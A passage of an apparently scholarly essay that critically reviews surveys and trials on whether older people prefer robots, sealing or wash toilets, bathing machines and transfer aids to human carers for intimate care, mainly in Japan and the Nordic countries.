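The best-known Japanese figures come from Orix Living, a company that runs private care homes and housing for older people. For *介護離職せず家族の介護と仕事を両立できると思うのは約1割* (2015), a press release on public attitudes to care, the company surveyed 1,238 people aged 40 and over online and asked whether they would want physical care from a robot if they needed care. Only 9.4 per cent actively wanted it. Another 69.0 per cent would accept it if someone recommended it, and the company combined these groups to report that 78.4 per cent were favourable. The company did not specify who would recommend the robot, though a doctor, a daughter and a short-staffed care home might each have different reasons for doing so.

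The company then asked the favourable respondents for their main reason. Of these, 52.7 per cent said that one does not have to be considerate towards a robot, the answer based on *ki o tsukau*. Another 26.5 per cent said that human hands would really be better but that they would feel reticent with a person, and 16.1 per cent thought a robot seemed safer. The 26.5 per cent of favourable respondents equals about 21 per cent of everyone who took part (0.265 × 78.4).

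About one respondent in five was counted as favourable to robots but said that a person would be better. Of the 19.3 per cent who refused a robot, 64.9 per cent said it was because they wanted human hands, which adds another 12.5 per cent of the whole sample. In total, about a third of respondents said they would rather have a human, and most of them are counted in the headline figure as supporters of robot care. The true share could be higher, because respondents could give only one reason. Someone who chose the answer about not having to be considerate may also think that human hands are better.

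These respondents seem to rank human help without the awkwardness first, a robot second, and human help as they expect to receive it last. They want the robot to relieve a strain that a different arrangement of human care might also remove, and this affects what it would mean to respect their answer.

Older respondents who were favourable to robot care were more likely to say that they would really prefer human hands. Orix Living's *介護ロボットによる身体介護を約8割が肯定的* (2013), which covers an earlier round of the same size, breaks down the reasons by age. Among favourable people aged 60 and over, 40.1 per cent of men and 37.2 per cent of women gave this answer, compared with 18.6 and 30.2 per cent of those in their forties. Including those who refused a robot, about 30 per cent of all respondents aged 60 and over were favourable to a robot but thought a human would be better. The 2012 round had a similar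 pattern. Younger respondents were more likely to say only that a robot needs no consideration, perhaps because old age was too far off for them to think about who would be helping them.

Respondents also had different human carers in mind. In 2015, the company asked whether they would want their husband or wife to care for them. Among men, 66.4 per cent said yes, including some who thought it would be difficult in practice, compared with 36.7 per cent of women. A woman may welcome a robot if she imagines her husband as the alternative, but turn it down if she imagines a nurse. Reluctance to be a burden can favour paid staff as well as machines. When asked about having dementia and no longer recognising the person closest to them, 71.1 per cent of respondents said they would go into a care home. The most common reason, given by 64.2 per cent of this group, was not wanting to cause trouble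 for someone they loved.

Orix Living did ask about toileting, in a question that had respondents choose from a list the robots they would want to use every day if they received robot care. Most chose a walking aid (64.3 per cent) and a toileting aid (52.7 per cent), with almost no difference between men and women. Fewer chose a transfer aid (48.3 per cent) or a robot to talk to (28.2 per cent). This matches the pattern in Hong Kong, where people who needed help leaned towards a robot for bathing and walking but not for entertainment. The list did not include a bathing robot, and respondents could choose as many robots as they liked without comparing any of them with a person.

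In 2018, support for robots was slightly higher. According to Nippon.com's *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers*, 13.1 per cent would like care from a robot, 71.2 per cent would accept it on recommendation and 14.7 per cent were opposed. The reticence answer came to 27.2 per cent, so supporters were about as likely as three years earlier to think human care was better. If only favourable respondents answered that question, as in 2015, this is about 23 per cent of everyone. The headline overstates the support, because most of the people it describes as welcoming robots said only that they would accept one on recommendation.

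A care-home operator ran these surveys and presented the answers in its publicity as evidence that human help is a psychological burden. The company has to find and pay carers, so it has an interest in finding that customers would accept machines. The numbers may still be accurate, and the company did publish the answer least convenient for it. But the choices it offered steered respondents towards its own interpretation. Two of the three specific reasons for accepting a robot were about the strain of dealing with people, and the list did not include valuing independence or expecting nobody else to come.

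### Three countries, one broad definition

A team led by Sayuri Suwa of Chiba University ran the main international comparison, sending questionnaires to older people, family carers and care professionals in Japan, Ireland and Finland between November 2018 and February 2019. *Developing a model to explain users’ ethical perceptions* (Ide, Suwa and colleagues, 2023) reports that 77.1 per cent of respondents in Japan, 70.3 per cent in Ireland and 52.8 per cent in Finland were open to the use of home-care robots, in answer to a yes-or-no question about their use in general. When the team asked respondents about using one in their own care, the shares were 72, 69 and 53 per cent.

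The figures are weak evidence about intimate care because the questionnaire defined a home-care robot as almost any device or system that monitors or supports older people or their carers, including machines for conversation, daily activities and managing medicines. Someone who wanted a pill reminder but would never let a machine undress them could truthfully answer yes. The functions that respondents valued most suggest that many had non-intimate help in mind. In all three countries, the top five included alerting the family to an unexpected change, reminding the older person of things to do, and reporting an intruder. Help with moving about also reached the top five in Japan and Ireland.

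The countries also differed in who answered. In Japan, 60 per cent of respondents were care professionals and only a third were older people, though some belonged to more than one group. In Finland, 59 per cent were older people, so comparing Japan with Finland partly means comparing care workers with older people. In Ireland, older people filled in 114 of the 178 questionnaires that Kodate, Donnelly and Suwa analysed in *Home-care robots*. Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots*, acknowledge that they had too few respondents to analyse older people separately in each country.

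The response in Japan was low as well. Home-care staff passed questionnaires on to 1,936 older people, and at most 176 replied, or about 9 per cent. People who answer a long questionnaire about robots are probably more interested in robots than people who don't. That interest mattered a good deal to the answers, because in all three countries Ide and colleagues found that people who followed news about robots, had a good impression of them and were willing to take part in research were more willing to use one.

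When Suwa and colleagues asked what mattered in the use of home-care robots, a guaranteed right to human care, whether or not one uses a robot, ranked first in Ireland (89.0 per cent) and Finland (93.4 per cent). Many Irish and Finnish respondents who were willing to use a robot evidently wanted one in addition to a human caregiver. Respondents in Japan put safety first, followed by performance and cost.

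A newer survey from the same team covers only Japan. Chiba University advertises it as a survey of 4,890 people, but the published results come from 1,122 potential users and 83 robot developers. People under 65 were the most willing to use a home-care robot, both for themselves and for their families, and women were slightly more positive than men. As in the Orix surveys, much of the enthusiasm came from people who were not close to needing care.

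The most representative sample comes from Switzerland. *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 telephone survey of 1,211 randomly selected adults in the country's three main language regions. People were more willing to accept robots for practical support than for companionship. The belief that robots would reduce the stress of caregiving explained more of the variation in people's acceptance than either fear of robots or fear that robots would replace human care. Practical support meant housework, giving information and connecting calls to the family. The survey did not ask about washing, dressing or using the toilet, so it does not show whether people would accept robots for intimate care.

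### A poll about bathing robots

Articles about bathing robots sometimes cite a poll in which nearly half of respondents wanted the robot to work without any human supervision. The poll appeared in *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014), an article on the robotics website Robohub. The respondents were Robohub readers, and the article doesn't give their number or ages.

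The poll asked what level of autonomy people would be comfortable with in a bathing robot. Besides those who wanted full autonomy, 39 per cent wanted to share control with the robot, 13 per cent wanted it to work by itself under human supervision, and 4 per cent wanted it to have no autonomy. The reported options did not include a human carer, so the poll cannot show that anyone prefers a robot to a person. It is useful mainly for the reasons people gave. Readers who chose full autonomy mostly said that bathing is private and that having a caregiver there is uncomfortable. Those who wanted partial control were worried about safety or wanted to adjust the bath to their liking, and a few were uneasy about their privacy with the robot. A robot that needs a supervisor in the room would appeal much less to the first group, but many of the others would not trust it without one.

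### When relatives and carers answer

Family members' views can be very different from those of the older people they look after. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025), relatives of older people who needed help with daily activities unanimously opposed using robots to care for them. They saw it as a violation of family values and feared breakdowns and loneliness. If the family could not manage, they would turn to nursing homes or paid services so that a human was still present. Their objection concerns what a family owes its parents. A mother might share it, or she might prefer a machine because she did not want her son to wash her. Interviews with the son cannot establish which she would prefer.

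Members of the public are divided when they imagine robots caring for older people. Some interviewees in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* (2025) thought that a robot would be less stressful than a person for washing or changing diapers, and that it would never lose its temper. Others would accept a robot only for someone who was unconscious or had no family or friends. They apparently saw a robot as a last resort, for when there was no human relationship to lose. They still stressed that the older person should decide.

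Health-care workers draw finer distinctions between tasks. Londoño and colleagues found that workers considered a robot that helps patients move about more ethically acceptable than one that helps them into bed. The workers also expected a bed-transfer robot to perform less well than one that delivers supplies or monitors vital signs. Among personal-care tasks, dependent people in Hong Kong leaned furthest towards a robot for walking, so the two groups may roughly agree on mobility. There is no comparable answer from care workers on bathing.

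### Imagined and real machines

Almost everyone in these surveys was judging a machine they had never used, and how they imagined it looked may have affected their answers. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (2026) reports which of several robots people of different generations would like to help them with daily activities. Baby boomers most often chose Nadine, a robot built to look like a woman, while Jibo, a small tabletop robot, was the least popular in every generation. This seems to contradict the experiments in which human-like robots made people feel more judged. But respondents were choosing a robot for daily help in general, and someone may want a robot with a human face to bring the tea but not to change an incontinence pad. Researchers would have to ask about each task separately to find out.

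Experience with a working machine may also change people's minds. Schönmann and colleagues cite a review by Savela and colleagues, which found that studies using actual robots were more likely to report positive attitudes than studies of hypothetical ones. In *Robotic Services Acceptance in Smart Environments With Older Adults* (2018), older people tried robots that did jobs such as taking out the rubbish and giving safety warnings. All of them said they would share their lives with a robot if they could no longer manage their daily tasks, and many would prefer its help to burdening their children. Their answers may have been generous because they had just spent time with working robots and the researchers running the trial. None of the robots washed people, so the trial didn't test how people felt about that. The closest thing to an informed preference about intimate care comes from people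 who have lived with a toileting or washing machine long enough to decide whether to keep using it.

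## Toileting machines in Japanese care

In Japan, some older people have used toileting machines for weeks or months, long enough to keep them, give them up or change how they used them. The most detailed record is a manual that 松井 and colleagues completed in March 2021 with funding from AMED, Japan's medical research agency. It includes case histories of five people who tried the Wrappon, a bedside toilet that seals waste in film. The Wrappon has no AI. The user sits on it as on any commode, then stands up, closes the lid and holds a button for at least a second. About 90 seconds later, a sealed bag drops into a tray.

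### Four people and a sealing toilet

A 93-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease lived in a group home in Tokyo. She could use the toilet by herself, but earlier accidents had left her ashamed and anxious, and she went about four times an hour during the day. She had once broken her thigh bone and took a tranquillizer that could make her unsteady, so staff worried about her falling at night. They planned to put a Wrappon beside her bed, let her practise using it during the day, and lay a sensor mat to alert them when she got up.

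She went on to use it about twice a night without help, though she still walked to the ordinary toilet for bowel movements. She said it was handy because it saved "the young ladies" trouble. 松井 and colleagues read this remark as a sign of greater self-respect, but it sounds more like reluctance to be a burden, since she was glad for the staff's sake. She fell once at night, without injury, and staff kept checking on her.

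An 84-year-old man with diabetes and dementia had lived alone until he broke a vertebra. He now split his time between his home and a small care facility, where he sometimes slept. The aim was for him to live at home again. He did not always reach the toilet in time, so staff planned to walk him there during the day and give him a Wrappon for the night.

He liked the Wrappon so much that he used it in the daytime too. He said it was close by and very reassuring, and the trial looked like a success at the first review. But having a toilet beside his bed gave him less reason to leave his room. He spent less time in the shared rooms and more time watching television in his own, and he gradually took to lying down. His incontinence got worse, his legs weakened, and he slept at the facility more often instead of going home. 松井 and colleagues suspect that staff had not been walking him to the toilet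 as planned. The revised plan restored those walks and limited the Wrappon to nights.

Early in the trial, this man would have told an interviewer that he clearly preferred the machine to the ordinary toilet, and he had tried both. He may not have foreseen how it would affect his legs and his chances of going home. The machine had also taken over a job that staff were supposed to do, apparently without anyone deciding that it should. Yasuhara warns that robots in care facilities can create such ethical dilemmas and advises nurses to work through them using six principles of nursing ethics. In this man's case, respect for his choice was a reason to leave the machine where he wanted it, while his health and the aim of going home were reasons to restrict its use. Staff could have restored the walks first, without taking anything away from him. 松井 and colleagues do not report whether he agreed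 to lose the machine during the day.

A 79-year-old woman with dementia used a wheelchair and called staff whenever she needed the toilet. At night they had to move her onto it in a dark, cramped room. Staff hoped that a Wrappon toilet beside her bed would reduce her accidents and their workload. But when they helped her onto it, she could not relieve herself. She said she wanted to go to the toilet, so they took her there. They ended the trial after two weeks.

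松井 and colleagues thought the woman had trouble understanding a new device. Her reaction would also make sense if she had understood it, because many people would find it hard to urinate next to their bed with a carer standing by. Her trial of the machine ended with a plan for more human help. Staff would no longer treat her accidents at night as failures. They would take her to the toilet before bed, stop taking her when she had no need, and send more than one carer when she called so that the visit was over quickly.

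A 91-year-old woman lived with her husband and child. She had lost muscle and broken a bone, and she walked to the toilet alone twice a night with a walking frame. She was having more accidents, and changing the sheets was a strain on her family. She strongly resisted letting anyone else deal with her waste, which ruled out an ordinary commode with a bucket. The family put a Wrappon toilet in the corner of her room, behind a partition that made it hard to see from the door. She could now dispose of her waste without anyone seeing it, and having the toilet in her room did not bother her. This fits Goffman's account of stigma, in which people try to control who finds out about a stigma they carry.

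The privacy the Wrappon gives also depends on who empties the tray. 松井 and colleagues list collecting several bags at once among its benefits, but they also instruct users to remove each bag before the next use. Someone who gets up to use it twice a night must then bend down to remove the first bag herself or have somebody come in to do it between uses.

### What the scores show

松井 and colleagues measured users' quality of life with the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0.9384 according to the manual. They also measured apathy on a scale from 0 to 42 and the burden on the carer on a scale from 0 to 88. Lower scores are better on both.

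| User | Quality of life | Apathy | Carer's burden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 93, group home | 0.82 → 0.82 | 16 → 8 | 16 → 6 | Kept it for nights |
| Man, 84, care facility | 0.94 → 0.84 | 29 → 14 | 19 → 19 | Cut back to nights |
| Woman, 79, serviced housing | No scores given | No scores given | No scores given | Stopped after two weeks |
| Woman, 91, own home | 0.51 → 0.94 | 20 → 21 | 47 → 40 | Judged useful |

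The 91-year-old's gain is the largest in the manual and the hardest to attribute entirely to the toilet. Her new score is the maximum, which should mean that she reported no problems with walking, washing, daily activities, pain or mood. A bedside toilet can save someone a walk at night, but it can't restore muscle strength. Her fracture may have been healing during the same period, or she may have understood the questions differently the second time. The 84-year-old man also had the maximum score before his trial, when he was unsteady and having accidents, which suggests that the questionnaire did not measure his condition well. The fifth user, an 83-year-old woman whose paid helpers came for fewer hours afterwards, improved only from 0.26 to 0.32.

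The apathy scores are also hard to interpret. The man's score halved even though he was withdrawing to his room, and the 91-year-old's barely changed even though her quality of life appeared to rise sharply. All four people in the table had some degree of dementia, which makes questionnaires less reliable.

The authors chose these cases, and they list the toilet's maker, Nippon Safety, among the cooperating organisations. There was no comparison group, and the users also got practice, extra attention and a review of their care plans, any of which might have helped them. Five cases cannot show how many people would benefit from a sealing toilet. They can show that someone who cannot bear others handling her waste can find a way to avoid it, and that someone who loves the machine can be worse off for having it. The manual is more credible because it includes a failure and a reversal, which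 an advertisement would have left out.

The cases also make it harder to claim a general preference for the machine. The 93-year-old and the 84-year-old used the ordinary toilet for bowel movements, and the 79-year-old wanted to use it every time. In their introduction, 松井 and colleagues ask whether people really want to relieve themselves anywhere but a proper toilet room.

### Flush toilets beside the bed

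In a project for the health ministry (厚生労働省), the Japanese Association of Occupational Therapists studied two nursing home residents who used a bedside flush toilet. The results appeared in 2018 as *排泄介護の各プロセスにおける効率的な支援を実現するための介護技術開発に関する検討*. The home had water and drainage connections in the walls of every bedroom, which few existing homes could add cheaply.

An 86-year-old man who used a wheelchair had asked for a flush toilet and had already had one beside his bed for four years, so staff had to fill in the "before" part of his assessment from memory. He had fewer accidents because he no longer had to travel to the toilet. But he went from needing some help with his clothes and with cleaning up afterwards to needing full help, because his bedside lacked the board he could lean on while standing at the ordinary toilet.

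A 93-year-old woman needed the toilet very often at night. With a flush toilet beside her bed, each visit took two transfers instead of four and five minutes of a carer's time instead of ten. Staff also expected her to sleep better, but the project did not measure her sleep.

Staff filled in the assessment forms for both residents, including the questions about how much mental strain the residents felt, so those answers show only what carers thought the residents felt. The results on time and transfers are fairly reliable, since anyone can count them. The project team also included employees of four equipment companies, among them the toilet manufacturer TOTO.

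### Bladder sensors

A bladder sensor helps in a different way from a bedside toilet. It might suit someone who, like the 79-year-old, wants the ordinary toilet, but who notices the urge too late. The Japan Research Institute lists four trials of DFree, the wearable sensor that gives notice before urination:

- In 2017, ten residents of two nursing homes tried it, and five of them dropped out. Five users managed to keep their pads dry or to urinate when staff took them to the toilet.
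- In 2020, the company that makes it ran a trial with 28 hospital patients. Just over half urinated independently more often than before, and more than 70 per cent of nurses felt that their burden had eased.
- In 2020 and 2021, 14 people in group homes for dementia tried it and two stopped. The other twelve had 32 per cent fewer accidents a day on average, and their quality of life improved on a questionnaire about incontinence.
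- In 2022, 18 people in ten facilities used it. Daytime toileting care took each worker three or four minutes less per day, and fewer users had very low scores for well-being.

The fall in accidents is the result most relevant to shame, because an accident can be embarrassing even when the carer is kind. But the group-home trial compared people before and during only seven days of use. None of the four trials lasted long enough to show whether residents keep wearing the sensor, which needs to be studied because the first trial had a high dropout rate. The Institute also notes that the trials measured quality of life in different ways, so their results cannot be combined.

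### Transfer aids and the people they lift

The Hug, which lifts a person from bed or wheelchair to toilet, has had more trials than any other device of its kind in the Japan Research Institute's review. In Yokohama, 95 per cent of 21 nursing home workers felt that it reduced their burden, and 76 per cent thought it helped to prevent back pain. Results were more modest in a Nagoya trial with 33 workers and five residents, where 18 workers reported less physical strain after three months and nine reported less back pain. In a later Nagoya trial with only two residents, they reportedly spent longer out of bed and had fewer injuries during transfers.

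The occupational therapists working for the health ministry followed the Hug more closely in two facilities. At one of them, residents had complained that nobody came when they called, and that staff looked so busy that they felt bad about needing help. They had reason to feel this way, since 56 per cent of the 469 care workers in the project's survey rated frequent calls for the toilet at night as a heavy psychological burden, a higher share than for any other toileting task. The managers hoped that the Hug would relieve both residents and staff.

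The Hug made each transfer slower. In a mock toilet, with a healthy woman playing the resident, staff at one facility took 39 seconds by hand and 114 seconds with the Hug. At the other they took 45 and 186 seconds. Staff noted that the delay could cause accidents when a resident urgently needed the toilet. But the machine put less sudden strain on carers' backs and held the resident upright while they dealt with the clothes. In some cases one carer could do what had previously taken two. For someone who minds being seen, having one carer in the room instead of two is a gain, even though the machine does none of the undressing or wiping.

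Residents did not take to the machine immediately. One said it was too frightening to use even after an explanation, while another was happy that it did not hurt her knees. A man in his nineties with dementia distrusted the machine and often refused it when staff first tried to use it for toileting. The therapists instead used it in his standing exercises, where he could get used to it with less pressure, then for transfers between bed and wheelchair, and finally for toileting. This took less than three weeks. A woman in her nineties began reaching for the machine herself after about ten days.

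These cases show that an early refusal may come from fear of an unfamiliar machine and can fade with practice, but not that residents came to prefer the Hug to physical help from a carer. A person with dementia who stops objecting may feel safe or may have learned that objecting changes nothing, so the woman's outstretched hand is better evidence that she felt safe than silence would have been.

Many staff were reluctant too. Some decided from the start that they could not use the machine, and others thought it quicker to lift residents by hand. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes similar reluctance at a nursing home in Kanagawa that was trying out the Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid robot Pepper. Care workers there stopped using the Hug within days. They found it cumbersome and slow to wheel from room to room, and it could lift only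 a few residents comfortably. Staff also had to move, clean, set up and watch over the robots, which left less time for residents.

The ministry's project and Wright's fieldwork had different outcomes but point to the same causes. One of the ministry's facilities recorded 201 uses of the Hug in 68 days, but care staff there chose the residents and checked with therapists that the machine suited them, and an occupational therapist trained the staff and followed progress every day or two. The other recorded 54 uses in 70 days, some of them standing exercises. A home that buys the machine without such support would probably get results closer to those Wright saw. Wright also watched what staff did when they weren't being surveyed, which makes the account a valuable check on the satisfaction figures.

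### How often anyone asked the residents

The Japan Research Institute lists eleven trials of the three kinds of device, but only three trials report a quality-of-life score for the people who used the machine.

| Device | Trials listed | Trials with a quality-of-life score for users |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside toilets | 2 | 1 |
| Bladder sensors | 4 | 2 |
| Transfer aids | 5 | 0 |

Most of the other results concern the staff's backs, stress and time. In a trial of Qurette, another bedside toilet, about 40 per cent of staff were reportedly able to provide care with more peace of mind. None of the listed results shows whether residents would rather have the machine or a person, and even a good quality-of-life score would not show this.

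Staff supplied some of the figures that appear to come from residents. In the health ministry's trial of the Hug, residents' satisfaction was above 80 per cent at the first facility and above 90 per cent at the second, but care workers filled in the log after each use, including the column for the resident's satisfaction. At the second facility, 17 of the 21 written comments were negative. The log is reasonable evidence that most transfers went smoothly, but weak evidence that residents liked them. In the ministry's survey, 35 per cent of care workers thought that new devices and robots would make residents more satisfied, 17 per cent disagreed, and almost half were undecided.

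The city of Okayama has focused more on residents. Since 2019 it has lent devices to local care providers and measured users' quality of life, daily activities, conversation and facial expressions. For devices that monitor bedrooms, the results ranged from no change to a slight improvement. National trials of the same kind of device in 155 facilities also found slightly better well-being. But these devices don't touch residents, so even this larger body of evidence has little to do with intimate care.

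Asking residents would usually not be difficult. The 93-year-old, the 84-year-old and the 79-year-old all had dementia, yet each expressed a clear opinion in a sentence. Researchers could collect such opinions systematically for each care task, and ask again after a few months to see whether people had changed their minds.

### Does Japanese culture explain acceptance?

Writers often explain Japan's interest in care robots by its culture. They usually say that older Japanese people accept machines Europeans would refuse because Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to have a spirit, and comics and films have portrayed robots as friends. Survey results seem to support this. *Care Robot Acceptance Tied to Ethical Perceptions, Report University Researchers*, a trade-press article in Robotics 24/7 on the survey of Japan, Ireland and Finland, reported that Japanese respondents were the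 most willing to use care robots.

But Ireland came close behind Japan in that survey, while Finland was well below both. If robot-friendly traditions were the main cause of openness, Ireland should have been nearer to Finland. The mix of respondents also differed between the countries. Chiba University's newer Japanese survey found openness too, but the university describes it as depending on privacy, safety and trust, which would probably matter to people in Ireland as well.

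The trials fit the cultural explanation even less well. Residents were afraid of the Hug, distrusted it or refused it, and care workers in several homes avoided it. The people who came to accept a machine did so for practical reasons: it was near the bed, spared their knees, or kept their waste out of sight. A belief that objects have spirits might make someone fonder of a robotic seal, but it probably wouldn't make them more willing to use a commode.

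Reluctance to be a burden is a better candidate for a cultural explanation, since Japanese has a common term for it and it appears often in Japanese surveys. The 93-year-old's remark about the young ladies is an example. But the idea that one cannot be a burden on a robot also appears in the literature from German-speaking countries, so the feeling is not unique to Japan. Culture may affect how readily people admit to it or how much it weighs against other concerns, but the Japanese trials cannot show this because they included no comparison with other countries.

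Japan may also have more of these machines for simpler reasons. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes several government programmes to promote robots in nursing homes, and long-term-care insurance covers most of the price of a sealing toilet. Familiarity probably helps too. Many older Japanese people have had a wash-and-dry seat at home for decades, and the occupational therapists found that the bedside flush toilet needed no special training because it looked like an ordinary one. This familiarity is a kind of cultural difference, but it concerns toilets more than robots, and people elsewhere could gain it by using these toilets.

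## Washing and toilet machines in the Nordic countries and elsewhere

In the Nordic countries, municipalities organise home care for older people and supply many of the machines used in it, so the office that pays a carer to wash someone may also pay for a machine to do it. Officials call these machines "welfare technology", a Scandinavian term from 2007 that covers devices ranging from medication dispensers to toilets that wash the user. Denmark's 2013 national strategy, which Dahler (2018) quotes in *Welfare Technologies and Ageing Bodies*, promoted such toilets as a way to give users more self-reliance and dignity while reducing strain on carers' backs. In *Decision makers' perceptions on implementing welfare technology in Swedish municipal elder care*, Swedish officials similarly describe welfare technology as protecting privacy and independence.

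A Danish municipality can supply a wash toilet when someone applies for one under the law on social services, or as workplace equipment under a law that protects employees. Of the eight users aged 70 to 84 whom Dahler interviewed, three had applied for their toilets and five had received them as workplace equipment. Henry, a former sailor in his eighties, liked his toilet but did not know why he had received it. The number of machines in Danish homes is therefore a poor measure of how many people asked for one.

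The same authority decides on both the machine and the carer, so getting a machine can also change what human help someone gets. Ellen, a blind woman in her eighties, received a wash toilet to help clear up her eczema. After that, she was no longer supposed to get help washing her private parts.

### A bathtub that staff operate

In 2011, an elder-care centre in the Danish municipality of Horsens began using a "robot bathtub". It contains no AI, and only the soaping and rinsing are automatic. The bather lies on a wheeled stretcher, which staff push into a cylinder that closes around the body from neck to feet. One or two carers undress the bather beforehand, may wash their hair during the bath, and dry and dress them afterwards. The control panel is on the outside, where the bather cannot reach it, and staff can look or reach in through curtained windows in the sides.

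A local manager expected the robot bathtub to save staff time and hoped it would make residents feel more self-reliant and dignified, according to DKNyt's news report *Grønt lys for badekabine til Horsens ældre*. Beedholm, Frederiksen and colleagues (2015) interviewed two managers, four nursing staff and two older users about what they thought of it after 6 to 17 months, in *Attitudes to a robot bathtub in Danish elder care*.

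One user, a man in his seventies, had used the bathtub twice and refused to go again. "It's a waste of time," he said, complaining that it only sprayed water and left him feeling damp. He also preferred an ordinary shower because it took only one carer, while the bathtub ideally needed two. Having a second carer in the room makes the bathtub worse for anyone who minds being seen undressed, though he did not give that as his reason.

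The other user, a woman who used the bathtub often, called it lovely but complained that she couldn't use her own soap. Neither objected to the idea of a machine, and the man said it would be fine if it worked. Beedholm and colleagues found that both judged the bathtub by whether it got them clean and dry.

The regional manager, who had pushed for the purchase, said the citizens loved the machine, but admitted that it did not work properly and had no economic potential. She counted it a success because staff had come to defend it, notably after an employee of another centre wrote to the local newspaper calling it impersonal and degrading. The staff themselves were lukewarm, saying the stretcher was too narrow for some of the intended users and that others refused to get in.

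One nurse came to like the bathtub after thinking about how the centre's residents were being bathed. She would not want to be bathed like that when she was old, so she would rather have the machine. Her preference was clearly conditional, because she was comparing the bathtub with care that she considered poor. In a second analysis, *What Was (Also) at Stake When a Robot Bathtub Was Implemented*, Beedholm, Frederiksen and Lomborg found that the project had led people to treat bathing as a problem that could offend older people's integrity and strain the staff.

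### A shower that people travel to

The shower cabin tried out at an assisted-living facility in Karlstad, Sweden, was better received. The Poseidon, then a late prototype from Robotics Care, has a seat on a mechanical arm that carries the user in and out. Several shower heads spray water and soap on the upper and lower body. The cabin also has frosted sides for privacy, a hand shower and an emergency alarm. It is automatic, and the study of it describes no AI.

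For *Elderly and care personnel's user experiences of a robotic shower*, Bäccman, Bergkvist and Kristensson (2020) interviewed six users and five staff before the shower arrived. Four or five months later, they interviewed five users and five staff. The users were aged 58 to 82 and stayed at the facility for one or two weeks a month. By the second interview, each had used the shower one to four times.

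Before the shower machine came, users described their ordinary showers, at home or at the facility, as rushed and impersonal. They had little say over when they showered or for how long. Some carers washed them thoroughly and others hardly got them wet. One user did as much as possible without help, but the home-care staff were in a hurry and took over. Some preferred a helper of their own sex. The facility's staff thought that showering worked well and that they adapted it to each person.

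After trying the new shower, users said they felt freer, mainly because they could wash themselves and decide when to stop. They still needed help with undressing, moving from the wheelchair to the seat, drying and dressing. Some had trouble with the hand shower or found the footrest in their way. A carer said that many users' hands were too weak to hold down the button while the seat moved. Some staff valued the ordinary shower as a time to talk, but the users did not mind losing that contact. One carer found that working out how to use the new machine together was also sociable.

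The most telling evidence came several months after the study ended, when some users were travelling from their own homes to the facility to use the shower, although home-care staff could have showered them where they lived. In May 2020, Bäccman and Bergkvist reported in *Digital assistive technology in health and elderly care* that the shower was still in use, mainly by people who came every week by electric wheelchair or transport service. Unlike survey respondents, these people had experienced both arrangements, and they went to some trouble to use the machine.

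Their choice doesn't show that they wanted to avoid people, since staff at the facility still helped them before and after the shower. They may also have enjoyed the outing, or preferred the facility's staff to hurried home-care workers. The researchers don't say how many people made the trip. Karlstad Municipality, which ran the facility's trial, also helped pay for the research, according to *Increased independence and integrity with an intelligent shower*, from CTF, the researchers' centre at Karlstad University. Municipal representatives chose the first group of users, and the researchers suspect that users held back criticism of staff they depended on.

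Staffing also limited use of the shower. The facility sometimes assigned an extra worker to coordinate it, and staff could not use it when that would have left the rest of the floor short of carers. Such a machine may therefore require a second carer on duty even if it lets someone wash without help.

The European research project I-SUPPORT designed a shower that is closer to what most people would call a robot. It combines a motorised chair with a soft robotic arm for washing, and the user can control it by speech, gestures or remote control. Speech could help people whose hands are too weak to press a button. But recognising gestures generally requires a camera or a similar sensor, which many people would not want in a shower.

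### Wash-and-dry toilets at home

The wash-and-dry toilet, which uses a water jet and warm air, is far more common than either bathing machine. *Transforming Bodywork in Eldercare with Wash-and-dry Toilets* (Hansen and Grosen, 2019) reports that Danish municipalities had about 4,600 in use by 2016, roughly double the number two or three years earlier. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, reports in *Slutmåling* (2017) that its members saw gains in self-reliance and dignity from their welfare technology, as well as relief for spouses. These are the municipalities' own assessments of a programme they ran together.

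Dahler's interviews show that a wash toilet can solve quite different problems. Emily, born in 1934, had Parkinson's disease and rheumatoid arthritis and had become incontinent after a knee operation. Washing herself several times a day was slow and painful. With the toilet, she felt cleaner and no longer had home care. She said she would rather fill her house with robots than have home-care assistants in it.

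She had no such objection to other people. She welcomed the men who delivered her groceries and put them in her fridge, and she employed a cleaner. She had once been a chief home-care nurse, and she objected to the municipality sending her "unskilled employees". She thought nurses would have understood her pain.

Inga could not wipe herself after breaking an arm. Before she got a wash toilet, she had to phone for a home-care assistant from the toilet and sometimes waited half an hour. She did not mind Danish women wiping her, but she did mind the men from other ethnic backgrounds whom the municipality sometimes sent. When she went to a concert, her friends wiped her, which she accepted as part of getting older. Her wish for a machine thus combined annoyance at waiting with an objection to particular helpers because of their sex and ethnicity, and once she had the wash toilet she did not have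 to explain which bothered her most.

Harry had Parkinson's disease and could use only one arm, so his wife had to wipe him. She applied for the toilet, worked out how to use it and stood beside him the first few times. After that he could use it alone, which gave them both some independence.

Ellen's toilet reduced her eczema but did not cure it, and she insisted that a home-care assistant still wash her every morning and apply ointment. She spoke of "taming" the assistants. The municipality's plan would have made her more self-reliant, but she used what control she had to keep a human helper.

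Anna had lived with rheumatoid arthritis since she was young and, after 30 years of home care, was used to both helpers and equipment. But it hurt her that her brother and sister-in-law saw her wheelchair, care bed and wash toilet as dependence on the state. She said that in their eyes she might as well be living in a poorhouse. A device that spares someone embarrassment in front of a carer can still carry a stigma within the family.

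*Arrangements of wash toilets and ageing bodies* (2024) draws on ten interviews in a large Danish municipality, possibly with some of the same people. Users' main difficulties were leakage and being unable to reach behind themselves. Some valued the toilet for independence, some for keeping others out of their intimate life and some for making it easier to be with other people. Others were simply pleased with it.

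Simple changes to a bathroom can make people less dependent, as can a more advanced toilet. Boge, in *The Impact of Bathroom Design on Privacy for Users with Special Needs*, found that many nursing homes had no adjustable toilets and put the flush and the toilet paper out of reach of someone sitting down. A resident there may need a carer only because the paper holder is badly placed. Panek and Edelmayer (2005) and their colleagues tested a toilet with adjustable height and tilt in a day-care centre, where 20 people gave it a satisfaction rate of 82.3 per cent, but this was the developers' own trial.

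### Why carers stop using the toilets

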